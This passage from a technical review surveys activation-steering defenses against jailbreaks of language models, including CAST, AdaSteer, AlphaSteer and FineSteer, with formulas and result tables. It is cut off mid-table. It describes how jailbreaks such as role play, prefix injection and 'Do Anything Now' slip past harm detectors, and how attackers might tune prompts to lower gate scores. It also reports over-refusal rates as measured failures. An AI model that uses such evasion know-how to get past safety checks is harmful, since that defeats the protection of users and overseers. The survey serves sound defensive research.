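CC-Delta clearly beat the dense vector on Llama and Qwen, but the two were nearly tied on Gemma-2-9B. On the rewriting attacks and the sixth template, which it had not learned from, CC-Delta beat the dense vector on all four models. But the reminder did better than CC-Delta on Llama with almost no downside, and the moderation filter did better everywhere. The study does not count how many harmless prompts the filter would block.

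PAIR remained a serious problem. CC-Delta raised safety scores against it from 17–22 without a defense to 25–36 within the 10-point limit. When losses of up to 25 points were allowed, scores reached 63–68 on three models but only 34 on Gemma-2-9B. The dense vector did worse in each case.

Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta preserved MMLU scores on three of the four models. Even at the strongest settings, MMLU fell by only 5.0 points on Gemma-2-2B, 3.8 on Llama and 0.9 on Qwen, compared with 30.8 on Gemma-2-9B. This is a real improvement on the losses in Phi-3 Mini, but MMLU understates the damage. At those settings, fluency fell from about 100 to 20 or less, and to zero on two models, while instruction-following scores fell from 66–85 to 24–30. The safety scores of around 99 therefore largely reflect garbled replies.

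### Does the choice of features explain the difference?

Assogba and colleagues tested the selection procedure on Llama-3.1-8B by removing parts of it. Averaging over the whole prompt instead of the request's tokens worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness, as did ranking features by the size of their shift without the statistical filter. With both changes, fluency and MMLU scores collapsed. Restricting the dense vector to the request's tokens made it ineffective against jailbreaks.

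The features CC-Delta selects are not obviously about refusal. On Llama, the highest-ranked feature responds to text about freedom of speech, but others in the top 25 have labels concerning music artists and health-conscious drinks. All 25 were weaker in the jailbroken prompts, and only six were active there at all. CC-Delta thus mostly restores what the jailbreak suppressed, but it is unclear exactly what that is. This weakens one reason for using SAEs, which is that people can inspect an edit and understand it.

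Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier SAE defenses did poorly because they steered only a handful of features, whereas effective mitigation often took tens to hundreds. That is plausible, but they did not run O'Brien and colleagues' method as a baseline. The two studies of Llama-3.1-8B also used different SAEs, at layers 6 and 17, and one clamped a feature while the other added a shift. Any of these differences could explain the better MMLU results.

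Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that amplifying refusal is often too weak when a disguised request has already made the model likely to comply, so they also suppress the features that support the harmful answer. For each prompt, they let the unsteered model begin its answer and use gradients to find the features that most support that beginning. They then regenerate the answer, setting those features to zero throughout and amplifying a fixed set of refusal features for the first few tokens.

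Ding and colleagues report far fewer harmful answers and more coherent refusals than with earlier SAE methods, some of which seemed safe only because their output had become incoherent. They tested their method on the 2B and 4B base versions of Qwen3.5, whereas O'Brien, Assogba and their colleagues steered chat models that already had safety training. The method also requires extra generation and gradient computation for each prompt, so it loses much of the speed advantage of a fixed vector.

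## Steering only when a detector fires

Clamping SAE features did far less damage when O'Brien and colleagues applied it only to prompts that a classifier had flagged. Conditional steering builds the whole defense around this idea. A detector reads the activations while the model processes the prompt and turns them into a score. If the score passes a threshold, the defense adds the steering vector while the model writes its answer. Otherwise the model runs exactly as it would with no defense. The edit is

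h ← h + gαr

where g is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. The detector adds little work, often a single dot product per prompt, because the model computes the activations anyway. It can also catch jailbreaks if, as in the Vicuna-13B experiments, harmfulness stays readable when the model complies.

### CAST

The best-known version is Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), from *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024). An unrelated fine-tuning method from 2026 has the same name. At each layer, CAST uses a behavior vector v, which causes refusal, and a condition vector c, which helps decide whether to apply v.

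To compute v, the researchers combined 100 Alpaca instructions with 100 pairs of openings, such as "Sorry I can't" and "Sure! Let me". They averaged the activations over the opening words and took the first principal component of the 10,000 resulting pairs. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so v should represent refusal rather than the subject of the request.

To compute the condition vector, the researchers used a language model to write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and again took the first principal component.

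At run time, CAST projects the activation h onto c and measures the cosine similarity between h and its projection. Leaving out a small nonlinear adjustment, this works out to

sim = |c·h| / (|c||h|)

For example, if c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the projection is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.6. An activation of (−3, 4) also gives 0.6, so the test ignores whether the activation points along c or against it. An automatic search over the training prompts chooses the layer, the threshold and whether steering turns on above or below that threshold. On Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the search chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048, so prompts counted as harmful when their activations at that layer were almost perpendicular to c. Once the condition is met, CAST adds αv at the layers chosen for steering for the rest of the answer.

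Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, the source of the 45 categories, and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
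| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Without any steering, Llama-2-13B-Chat, a heavily safety-trained model, refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought three models that had refused relatively little to about the same level. Always-on steering increased refusals of harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and one small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

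This was a fairly easy test for the detector. The harmful prompts were plain requests, not jailbreaks, and were very different from the everyday Alpaca instructions. The test prompts also came from the same two sources as the prompts used to build the condition vector.

The gate can also enforce rules unrelated to harm. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for subjects such as legal opinions and health advice, then combined them so that a match with any one triggers steering. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which might suit a health assistant. This restriction worked better for subjects that differ sharply from the others.

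### InferAligner: a vector from a safer model

A steering vector can only amplify refusal if the model has learned to refuse. Companies often fine-tune a base model for a special purpose without any safety training, which leaves little refusal to amplify. *InferAligner* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore takes the steering vector from another model.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately for finance, medicine and mathematics. For each of these models, they computed the average difference between its last-token activations on 64 harmful and 64 harmless prompts. They used this vector only to detect harmful prompts. Steering is applied when a prompt's projection on the vector exceeds the average projection of the training prompts, which lies halfway between the two groups' averages. They computed the steering vector in the same way, but from Llama-2-Chat. The chat model and the fine-tuned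 models share a base model, which is probably why a direction from the chat model is still meaningful in the fine-tuned ones.

The jailbreak test put 50 harmful instructions into each of ten jailbreak prompts, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the replies. InferAligner cut the attack success rate from 48.2% to 0.2% on the finance model, from 21.4% to zero on the medical model and from 42.2% to zero on the math model. Each model's accuracy on its own subject stayed the same to one decimal place.

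The unchanged accuracy suggests that the gate almost never opened on these questions, but few of them would trigger a harm detector anyway. They included grade-school math problems and questions about the sentiment of financial news. Simply fine-tuning Llama-2-Chat for each subject, instead of the base model, was nearly as safe, and 1.0% to 2.6% of jailbreaks succeeded. The borrowed vector is therefore most useful when someone has already fine-tuned an unsafe model and does not want to train it again.

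### ALTSTEER: refusing and then helping

Steering toward refusal usually produces a short, standard refusal. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tries to steer the model toward a refusal followed by something useful, such as an explanation or a safe alternative.

Their gate averages the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's activation and the refusal vector over all L layers:

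s = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l, r_l)

The gate opens when s is above zero. The refusal vector is the difference between the model's representations of harmful prompts it refuses and harmful prompts it answers, so harmfulness should mostly cancel out.

A second vector points from bare refusals toward explained ones. To obtain it, the researchers gave the model the same harmful prompts under two system prompts. One asked for a one-sentence refusal and nothing else, and the other asked for a refusal, a reason and one safe suggestion. They then removed the part of the difference that lies along the refusal vector. While the model writes, the strengths of the two vectors change with the token number i:

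λ_ref = 1.5(1 − √(i/512))

λ_alt = 1.0(1 + √(i/512))

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the refusal vector's strength falls from 1.5 at the first token to 0.75 by token 128, while the alternative vector's rises from 1.0 to 1.5. When asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, the steered model declined and then offered to explain how to find and report them responsibly.

With ALTSTEER, the share of answers containing a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1% on four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4o as judge. But the answers also became longer, and among those that offered an alternative, the proportion containing harmful detail rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because answers with an alternative were also more common, the share of all requests that received both an alternative and harmful detail rose from 2% to about 13%. ALTSTEER made no real difference on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which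 already offered a safe alternative 84.3% of the time.

### The gate moves the problem into the detector

In the worked example from the section on always-on steering, the model refuses when a prompt's refusal score is above 5. Now suppose a separate detector estimates the probability of harm, and the defense adds 5 to the refusal score when this estimate is above 0.5. The numbers are again invented.

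| Prompt | Refusal score | Detector | Score after steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8 | 0.99 | 13 | Refused, as before |
| The same request, jailbroken | 3 | 0.80 | 8 | Now refused |
| The same request, better disguised | 3 | 0.40 | 3 | Answered: a miss |
| Ordinary question | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | Answered, as before |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 2.5 | 0.30 | 2.5 | Answered, as before |
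| Another such question | 2.5 | 0.60 | 7.5 | Refused: a false alarm |

With the gate, steering can raise a jailbreak's refusal score from 1 to 6, and the model refuses it without also refusing the harmless question at 2.5. Always-on steering could not do this. But the gate helps only if the detector ranks the prompts better than the refusal score does. When the detector misses a jailbreak, the model is as vulnerable as it would be without steering. A false alarm does more harm than always-on steering would, because the defender has probably chosen a strong push, assuming harmless prompts would never receive it.

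If the detector used only the refusal score, gating would be no better than lowering the refusal threshold. This is a concern for ALTSTEER, whose gate measures how closely the activation aligns with the refusal vector. A jailbreak that suppresses the refusal direction would tend to close the gate and so prevent steering. Kwon and colleagues tested plain harmful requests, so they didn't measure how often this happens.

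Even on those requests, catching more harmful prompts meant opening the gate for more harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gate opened for 76.5% of harmful prompts, and 95.9% of the prompts that opened it were harmful. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 caught 96.7% of harmful prompts, but only 64.7% of the prompts that opened the gate were harmful. In the same study, CAST's gate opened for many ordinary math questions.

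In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested a detector on RWKV-6, a recurrent model. It flagged every plain harmful prompt, but none of the same requests when they were put inside "Do Anything Now", a widely circulated role-play jailbreak. Steering would therefore have stayed off for these prompts, even though applying it to every prompt reduced the attack's success from 19% to 8%.

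Detectors can also respond to the jailbreak template instead of the harm. When Bosco and Srinivasan trained detectors for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, both fired on every harmless request placed inside a jailbreak template. Adding such requests to the training data as harmless examples fixed this on both models. These failures involve ordinary prompts, but an attacker who knows about the detector can also search for wording that evades it.

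### A test on Falcon-Mamba

Bosco and Srinivasan ran their most thorough tests on Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. It carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention, but its layers still add their outputs to a residual stream. The detector is a linear classifier that scores each prompt once. If it fires, the defense adds a refusal vector at eight layers throughout the answer.

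They compute this vector as the usual difference of averages, but from each layer's own output, before that output is added to the residual stream. In their experiments, the results depended on where they measured the vector but changed little with where they added it.

The main test used 200 harmful prompts per attack, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. Prefix injection tells the model to begin with words of agreement, and fictional framing presents the request as part of a story. The first three columns show attack success rates.

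| Defense | Prefix injection | Role play | Fictional framing | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 81.5% | 87.0% | 12.0% |
| Always-on steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 86.0% |
| Gated steering | 5.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% |
| CAST variant | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.0% |

Gated steering kept the full benefit of always-on steering without the added over-refusal. The over-refusal test was weak, though, because the detector's training data included harmless prompts of the same kind. Gated steering also reduced the success rate of prefix injection on other models, from 98% to 14% on Mistral-7B and from 25% to zero on Llama-3.1-8B. Role play was harder to defend against. On Falcon-Mamba, many answers opened with a disclaimer, but some then drifted back into the character and complied. On Mistral-7B, steering raised the success rate of role play from 63.5% to 78.0%.

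CAST's output on harmful prompts was mostly broken and repetitive, and only 7% to 11% of it passed a coherence check. Llama Guard still scored it as compliance, though a harm classifier might be expected to treat garbled text as safe. The 100% attack success rate therefore does not mean that CAST helped the attackers. Attack success rates need a separate coherence check, whichever judge produces them.

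This version of CAST also differed slightly from Lee and colleagues' design, using Bosco and Srinivasan's detector instead of the similarity test. Unlike Bosco and Srinivasan's own defense, it took its direction from the residual stream. The strength of the push was at least part of the problem. In a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker push along a residual-stream direction cut prefix injection from 27.5% to 7.5% and kept the text fully coherent.

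### What does steering add to a detector?

The simplest alternative to conditional steering is to return a fixed message, such as "I can't help with that", whenever the detector fires. This requires no steering vector or search for the right steering strength, avoids the garbled text that steering can produce, and saves the compute needed to generate an answer.

Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two on Falcon-Mamba with the same detector and threshold. They counted refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so their figures can't be compared with those in the previous table. OR-Bench-hard is a set of difficult prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

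| Defense | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed refusal | 0% | 2.0% | 47.5% |
| Gated steering | 0% | 2.0% | 46.3% |

Steering added nothing here beyond what the detector already provided. The researchers say so, and they present their gate as evidence about where models represent refusal, not as the best defense to deploy.

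In some cases a fixed refusal message should work better than steering. Gated and always-on steering let through the same 30% of role-play attacks, which suggests that the detector flagged nearly all of them but steering failed to stop the answers. A fixed message would have stopped them. Steering also failed after detection on Codestral-Mamba, a coding model with little safety training. The detector fired on every jailbroken harmful prompt that Bosco and Srinivasan tried, but no strength of steering produced coherent refusals, because the model had hardly learned to refuse. A vector borrowed from a safer model might help, though a fixed message would work without one.

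On OR-Bench-hard, steering flagged prompts led to almost as many false refusals as refusing them all would have. Steering might reduce false refusals because the model could still recognize a harmless question and answer it. However, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and the steered model refused 94% of those. Out of 100 harmless prompts, a fixed rule of refusing every flagged prompt would therefore refuse 21, and the steered model about 20.

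Another possible advantage is more useful refusals. ALTSTEER produces them but also leaks more detail, and rewriting can produce them without steering. Kwon and colleagues also tried letting the model answer normally, detecting bare refusals with a simple rule, and asking the model to rewrite them using a related safety guideline. On Llama-3.1-8B, this matched or beat ALTSTEER on all four sets of harmful requests in the share of answers that both refused and offered an alternative. It needed an average of 1.6 model calls per request, so ALTSTEER's advantage is mainly that it uses less computation.

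Steering might also conceal the detector. A fixed message shows an attacker that a filter has fired, which could help them learn where its boundary lies, while a steered refusal could pass for the model's own. None of the studies in this section tested this. The benefit may be small, since an attacker can see that the request failed whatever the wording, and a defender could vary the fixed message or copy the model's usual phrasing. Steered refusals are also often formulaic; Kwon and colleagues found that earlier steering methods frequently produced the same few short replies.

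Steering strength could also vary with the detector's signal, so that a slightly suspicious prompt is steered only slightly. The gates described here are all on or off. Dang and colleagues' TERM adjusts its intervention continuously, but it damps a layer's own update instead of adding a refusal vector. None of the researchers cited in this section compared a graded intervention with a fixed refusal triggered by the same signal. There may be little room for grading on Falcon-Mamba, because only one of the strengths tried both stopped the attack and left the text coherent.

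## Setting the strength of steering for each prompt

In the worked example, a jailbroken request has a refusal score of 3, a harmless question that sounds dangerous scores 2.5, and the model refuses anything above 5. Setting the steering strength by the refusal score doesn't solve the problem. A better jailbreak with a score of 1 needs a bigger push than one at 3, so the strength has to rise as the score falls. The harmless question at 2.5 would then get a bigger push than the jailbreak at 3. For example, a push of 6 − s, where s is the refusal score, brings every prompt to exactly 6, so the model refuses everything, including an ordinary question that scores 0.

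The defender needs a second source of information. Conditional steering gets it from a detector but uses it only to switch steering on or off. Adaptive steering uses it to set the size of the push, and sometimes its direction. Suppose the push is 6p, where p is the detector's estimate in the previous section's table. The better-disguised jailbreak, which the gate missed at p = 0.40, moves from 3 to 5.4, and the model refuses it. The harmless question with p = 0.30 moves from 2.5 to 4.3, and the model still answers it. Lowering the gate's threshold to 0.35 would also catch the disguised jailbreak, but every harmless prompt above that threshold would get the full push.

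### AdaSteer: two measurements

*AdaSteer*, published in April 2025, measures each prompt along two axes. To find them, the researchers sort prompts by whether the unsteered model answers, average the activations at the last token, and subtract:

d_R = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

d_H = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

The rejection direction d_R is the difference between refused and answered harmful prompts, so harmfulness should largely cancel out. The harmfulness direction d_H is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the model answers, so refusal should cancel out. Despite its name, d_H points toward harmlessness. Computing these directions takes very little data. Each group of prompts contained 15 for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and five for Gemma-2-9B.

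A prompt's position on each axis is its distance from μ, the average activation of the harmful prompts that the model answers:

p_R = (h − μ)·d_R

p_H = (h − μ)·d_H

The average positions on Llama-3.1-8B show why one axis is not enough. They cover only prompts that the unsteered model answers.

| Prompts | Rejection axis, p_R | Harmlessness axis, p_H |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | −26 | −17 |
| Six other jailbreaks | −75 to −64 | −26 to −13 |
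| Harmless prompts that sound dangerous | −46 to −41 | 15 to 18 |
| Ordinary instructions | −51 | 6 |

On the rejection axis, the harmless prompts lie between GCG and the other jailbreaks, so no single cutoff separates them from all the attacks. On the second axis, the averages for harmless prompts are all positive, and the averages for jailbreaks are all negative.

Two straight lines then turn the positions into strengths:

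λ_r = w_r p_R + b_r

λ_c = w_c p_H + b_c

To fit the line for λ_r, the researchers take harmful prompts that the model answers, find the strength at which steering makes it refuse, and record that strength with the prompt's position. For λ_c, they keep this steering on, take harmless prompts that the model now wrongly refuses, and record how much steering in the opposite direction makes it answer. They adjust both lines by trying nearby values on a validation set, which includes four handwritten jailbreak templates. The paper calls this fitting method logistic regression, although the formulas are linear. Upper and lower limits keep the strengths in a range where the model still writes sensibly.

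For Llama, w_r is −0.02, b_r is −1.2, and the limits on λ_r are 0.08 and 0.22. A prompt at −69, the average for jailbreaks in less common languages, gets a strength of 0.18. At −75, the line gives 0.30, which the upper limit cuts to 0.22. At −26, where the GCG prompts lie, it gives −0.68, which the lower limit raises to 0.08. A typical instruction also gets 0.08. Because the lower limit is above zero, AdaSteer pushes every prompt toward refusal and relies on λ_c to cancel the push on harmless ones.

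The full update, applied at every layer and token position, is

h ← h + λ_r d_R + λ_c v

where v is meant to make the model more willing to answer. The published formula is v = d_R(d_R·d_H), which makes v a multiple of d_R. With k for the number d_R·d_H, the update becomes

h ← h + (λ_r + kλ_c)d_R

The researchers reverse v if adding it does not make the model more compliant. The activation moves along only one line, although the paper describes this as steering in two directions. The second measurement changes how far the activation moves.

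### How much each part of AdaSteer contributes

The main test applied each of seven attacks to 100 harmful requests, but GPT-4o judged only whether the model refused. The table also shows results with one of the two strengths removed. The middle column covers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The win rate is for ordinary instructions, and 50% again means no difference from the original model.

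| Model and defense | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 44.6% | 94.4% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% | 97.9% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer without λ_r | 39.6% | 98.6% | 50.7% |
| AdaSteer without λ_c | 91.6% | 74.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 41.4% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer | 91.7% | 91.1% | 48.4% |
| AdaSteer without λ_r | 46.0% | 96.6% | 48.8% |
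| AdaSteer without λ_c | 92.9% | 79.6% | 36.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 30.3% | 86.3% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer | 85.9% | 92.8% | 48.3% |
| AdaSteer without λ_r | 56.6% | 88.7% | 50.0% |
| AdaSteer without λ_c | 92.1% | 90.2% | 33.1% |

The paper gives 38.1% for undefended Llama, but its figures for the seven attacks average 44.6%.

Nearly all the protection comes from λ_r, while λ_c reverses much of the damage that steering does on harmless prompts. On Gemma, λ_c also lowers protection by about six points. AdaSteer even reduced Gemma's refusal rate on GCG prompts from 90% to 86%.

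The researchers also replaced v with the reverse of d_R. The model still refused between 87% and 92% of jailbreaks and answered at least 90% of the harmless prompts. This result is expected if v already lies along d_R.

The results on Qwen are harder to explain because the second axis does not separate jailbreaks, which average 40 to 55, from harmless prompts, which average 37 to 43. The researchers attribute Qwen's good results to further tuning on the validation set. If so, the two-axis account does not explain why AdaSteer works on this model, and settings tuned on four templates may not suit a new attack. Qwen is also the only one of the three models that answered fewer harmless prompts with AdaSteer than without it.

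### AlphaSteer: deriving a push that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer, which Sheng and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, replaces AdaSteer's hand-tuned lines with a matrix computed from data:

h ← h + λΔh

The matrix Δ is the same for every prompt, but the push Δh depends on the activation. Let the columns of H_b be activations from harmless prompts and those of H_m activations from harmful ones. Ideally, Δ would satisfy

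ΔH_b = 0

ΔH_m = R

where R repeats the refusal vector r in every column. Harmless prompts would get no push, and every harmful prompt would get exactly r.

To satisfy the first condition, Sheng and colleagues look for directions in which the harmless activations have no component at all, known as their null space. These are the eigenvectors u of H_b H_bᵀ with eigenvalue zero. For such a vector,

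uᵀH_b H_bᵀu = |H_bᵀu|² = 0

so u is perpendicular to every harmless activation in the set. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and removes the rest. Thus PH_b = 0. If Δ has the form MP, then ΔH_b = MPH_b = 0 for any matrix M.

This leaves M free for the second condition. The researchers choose it by regression, minimizing

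‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖²

The first term measures how far the pushes on harmful prompts are from r. The second, weighted by β, discourages large entries in the matrix, which could fit the training prompts too closely. The solution has a closed form,

M = RH_mᵀPᵀ(PH_m H_mᵀPᵀ + βPPᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalized matrix inverse. Fitting everything for Llama-3.1-8B took 90 seconds.

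Every column of R is the same vector r, so Δ can only produce multiples of r. It must have the form rwᵀ for some fixed vector w, and the update reduces to

h ← h + λ(w·h)r

AlphaSteer is therefore ordinary refusal steering, except that a linear detector, w·h, sets the strength for each prompt. The constraint makes the detector output zero on the harmless prompts used for fitting.

### A two-dimensional example

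Suppose activations have only two coordinates. All the harmless activations used for fitting lie along (1, 0), and there is one harmful activation, at (1, 2). The null space is the vertical direction, so P turns any (x, y) into (0, y). The harmful activation becomes (0, 2). Leaving out the β term, the matrix that turns this into r is

Δ = r(0, ½)

which means w = (0, ½). The push is r multiplied by half of the activation's second coordinate:

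| Prompt | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, like the fitting set | (1, 0) | None |
| Harmful, like the fitting set | (1, 2) | r |
| Unusual but harmless | (1, 0.4) | 0.2r |
| Jailbreak that looks harmless | (3, 0) | None |
| Jailbreak on the opposite side | (1, −1) | −0.5r |

The unusual harmless prompt gets a push because it has a component that none of the fitting prompts had. The data don't show whether that component is a sign of harm or just an unfamiliar subject, so the matrix treats it as partly harmful. The mathematical guarantee covers only activations that can be built from those in the harmless fitting set, not all harmless prompts, and it doesn't ensure that harmful prompts are caught. In the last row, the push points away from refusal, because reversing the sign of the input to a linear rule reverses the push. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens with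 real jailbreaks.

Even the guarantee for the fitting set is approximate. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 harmless prompts, and activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates. With more prompts than coordinates, the activations will usually extend at least slightly in every direction, leaving little or no exact null space. The researchers therefore treat the smallest 60% of the eigenvalues as zero. A harmless prompt can still have a small component in the corresponding directions and receive a small push.

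### AlphaSteer's results and their limits

Sheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o again judged the replies. They also applied the same refusal vector to every prompt, which shows how much the matrix contributes. The first column gives the average across the attacks. The GSM8K column covers a sample of 100 problems.

| Model and defense | Jailbreaks refused | XSTest answered | GSM8K |
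|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 49.4% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Always-on steering | 100.0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 92.7% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Always-on steering | 100.0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Always-on steering | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 98.1% | 79.2% | 79% |

The matrix defends against jailbreaks nearly as well as the vector, with almost none of the vector's damage to performance on these benchmarks. It was least effective against cipher attacks on Llama, where the model refused 63% of them.

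These averages can't show whether AlphaSteer is better than AdaSteer, because the two studies got different results even without a defense. For example, undefended Qwen2.5-7B refused 92% of requests inside the same role-play template in the AdaSteer study and 25% in the AlphaSteer study, although some of the same researchers worked on both. The later section on the drawbacks of steering covers independent tests of both methods.

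AlphaSteer adjusts the strength of steering between prompts, but the defender still has to choose the overall strength λ, and a small change in λ can greatly affect how often the model refuses. Sheng and colleagues tested FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reversing its characters or words. At λ = 0.4, Llama refused between 0% and 15% of the prompts in three versions of this attack. At λ = 0.5, the setting used in the main test, it refused 84% to 100%.

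The researchers removed all math from the harmless fitting set to test whether the protection for harmless prompts extends to a new subject. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84% on Llama, but fell from 95% to 91% on Qwen and from 79% to 78% on Gemma. The other harmless prompts evidently covered most of the math activations, as the share covered fell only from 0.97 to 0.92 by the researchers' measure.

Shrinking the whole set did more damage. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted AlphaSteer with only 2,000 harmless prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of XSTest prompts answered fell from 88% with the full set to 60%. On Qwen, it fell from 96% to 70%, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 95% to 55%. These researchers were promoting a competing method, but the derivation would also suggest this result, because with a smaller fitting set, more directions look unused by harmless prompts and more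 harmless prompts outside the set extend into them.

### FineSteer: modeling the harmful prompts instead

The subjects of harmless prompts are almost unlimited, so any collection of them will have gaps. FineSteer starts from the harmful prompts, which Weng and colleagues expect to occupy a smaller part of activation space. They center the activations of known harmful prompts on their mean μ and use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary. With these directions as the columns of V, the gate measures what share of a new activation's squared distance from μ lies along them:

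s = |Vᵀ(h − μ)|² / |h − μ|²

A score of 1 means that the activation differs from the average harmful prompt only in ways that harmful prompts typically differ from one another. The threshold is set so that a small share ε of the known harmful prompts score below it. Above the threshold, the gate g is fully open. Below it, the gate closes gradually:

g = (F(s)/ε)^γ

Here F(s) is the share of known harmful prompts that score s or lower, and γ is a number above 1 that controls how quickly steering fades. For example, if ε is 0.05, γ is 2 and 1% of the known prompts score s or lower, the gate reduces steering to (0.01/0.05)² = 4% of its full strength. A defender who also has harmless examples can instead fit a logistic curve to s.

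FineSteer also computes the direction of the push for each prompt. For every harmful training prompt, the researchers subtract the model's activation with an undesired response from its activation with a preferred one. They group these differences into clusters, whose centers c_j serve as standard corrections, and mix them:

v(h) = Σ a_j(h)c_j + Uβ(h)

The weights a_j come from an attention calculation that compares the prompt's activation with each center. The second term adds smaller adjustments along the main directions U in which the differences vary, with a small network β choosing the amounts. Training brings v(h) close to the difference measured for each prompt. The final edit is then

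h ← h + λg(h)v(h)

On the same attacks, FineSteer raised the share of jailbreaks refused to 98.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 91.3% and 97.4% for AlphaSteer. Much of the gain on Llama came from cipher attacks, where the share refused rose from 59% to 93%. The models answered almost as many XSTest prompts as before, 90.6% on Llama and 96.0% on Qwen. Fitting the gate with only 2,000 harmless prompts changed these rates by less than a percentage point. FineSteer took 0.05 milliseconds longer per token than AlphaSteer.

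The gate matters more than the mixture. Weng and colleagues found that Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was 95% with the gate but 34% when they steered every prompt. Replacing the mixture with a single fixed vector lowered refusals from 97% to 88% on ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests inside tasks such as editing code, though the researchers note that one direction is enough to make a model refuse. The mixture has a clearer purpose in their other application, reducing false statements, because different errors may need different corrections.

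The gate detects only harmful prompts that resemble those used to build it. A new kind of jailbreak could score low, and FineSteer would then apply little or no steering, just as AlphaSteer might push a new kind of harmless question toward refusal. Weng and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker might write prompts to lower the score. They tested models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

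### Training on simulated jailbreaks

AlphaSteer is also weaker against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, fitted it on Mistral-7B with one family of attacks after another. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, a model-based measure of harmfulness (lower is safer). Fitting only on GCG reduced the GCG score to 8.8%, but the other five families still averaged 32.3%. The PAIR score stayed above 35% until PAIR was included in the fitting data, then fell to 7.8%. PAIR scored 62.9% without a defense, so AlphaSteer partly protected against attacks it was not fitted on.

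Sheng and colleagues reported much better results on unseen attacks. They excluded all the test families from their fitting data, but half of their 2,000 harmful prompts came from a collection of other jailbreaks. Fitting on a varied set of jailbreaks probably helps, though a new attack may still not resemble any of them.

Chen and colleagues therefore simulate how a jailbreak might change the activations, instead of training on jailbreak prompts. Their training data consist of 1,000 undisguised harmful requests, 500 ordinary instructions and 500 harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

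To do this, they search for directions that cause a large and consistent change in later layers when added at an early layer. Many of these directions turn out to make the model comply. In a preliminary test with 128 directions on Llama-3-8B, an average of 62 per prompt produced a successful simulated jailbreak. During training, the researchers add such a direction v, scaled by a fixed amount ρ, to the activation h_r of a harmful request that the model refuses:

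h_sim = h_r + ρv

The defense is a small neural network f that assigns a single number to each activation. It works like a height on a map, with refusal on high ground. To steer, the method takes several small steps uphill:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which f increases fastest at the current activation h, and η is the step size. Both the direction and the size of the push can change from one activation to the next, unlike in AlphaSteer, where every push is a multiple of r.

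Training alternates between attack and defense. In the attack step, the researchers look for directions v that produce simulated jailbreaks in flat regions, where the current network would barely move them. In the defense step, they update f so that:

- refused harmful requests sit higher than everything else
- the ground is flat around harmless prompts, so that steering leaves them alone
- the ground is steep around the simulated jailbreaks
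- slopes above 1 incur a penalty, which keeps the map from becoming arbitrarily steep

The next table compares this method with AlphaSteer by average StrongREJECT score across six attacks. The over-refusal columns show false refusals on OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Harm, no defense | Harm, AlphaSteer | Harm, Chen and colleagues | Over-refusal, no defense | Over-refusal, AlphaSteer | Over-refusal, Chen and colleagues |
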